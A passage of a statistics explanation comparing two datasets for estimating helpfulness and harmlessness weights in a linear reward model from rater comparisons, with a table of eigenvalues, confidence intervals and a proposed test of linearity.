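| Eigenvalues of Σ | 1.25 and 0 | 1.20 and 0.04 |
| Weakest direction | (1, 2), exactly null | Close to (1, 2), weak |
| Best-determined combination | w₁ − 0.5w₂ between 1.45 and 1.55 | Same |
| Helpfulness weight | About 1.5 or more, if neither weight is negative | 1.89 to 2.11 |
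| Harmlessness weight | Anything from 0 up | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| Ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness | Anything above about 0.5 | 1.75 to 2.37 |
| Verdict at d = (1, −1) | Undecided | Response 1 |

The ranges in the last column are 95% confidence intervals. The first dataset cannot support the claim, despite its size. The second supports it in the declared units, so the researcher can say that a drop from the top to the bottom of the harmlessness scale offsets a gain of 0.42 to 0.57 points in helpfulness.

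The report should add that two weights can always fit two kinds of comparison exactly, so these data do not test whether the reward is linear. A third kind of comparison, with d = (1, −1), would test this. The fitted weights predict that about 73% of raters will choose response 1, and a very different share would show that the model is wrong.
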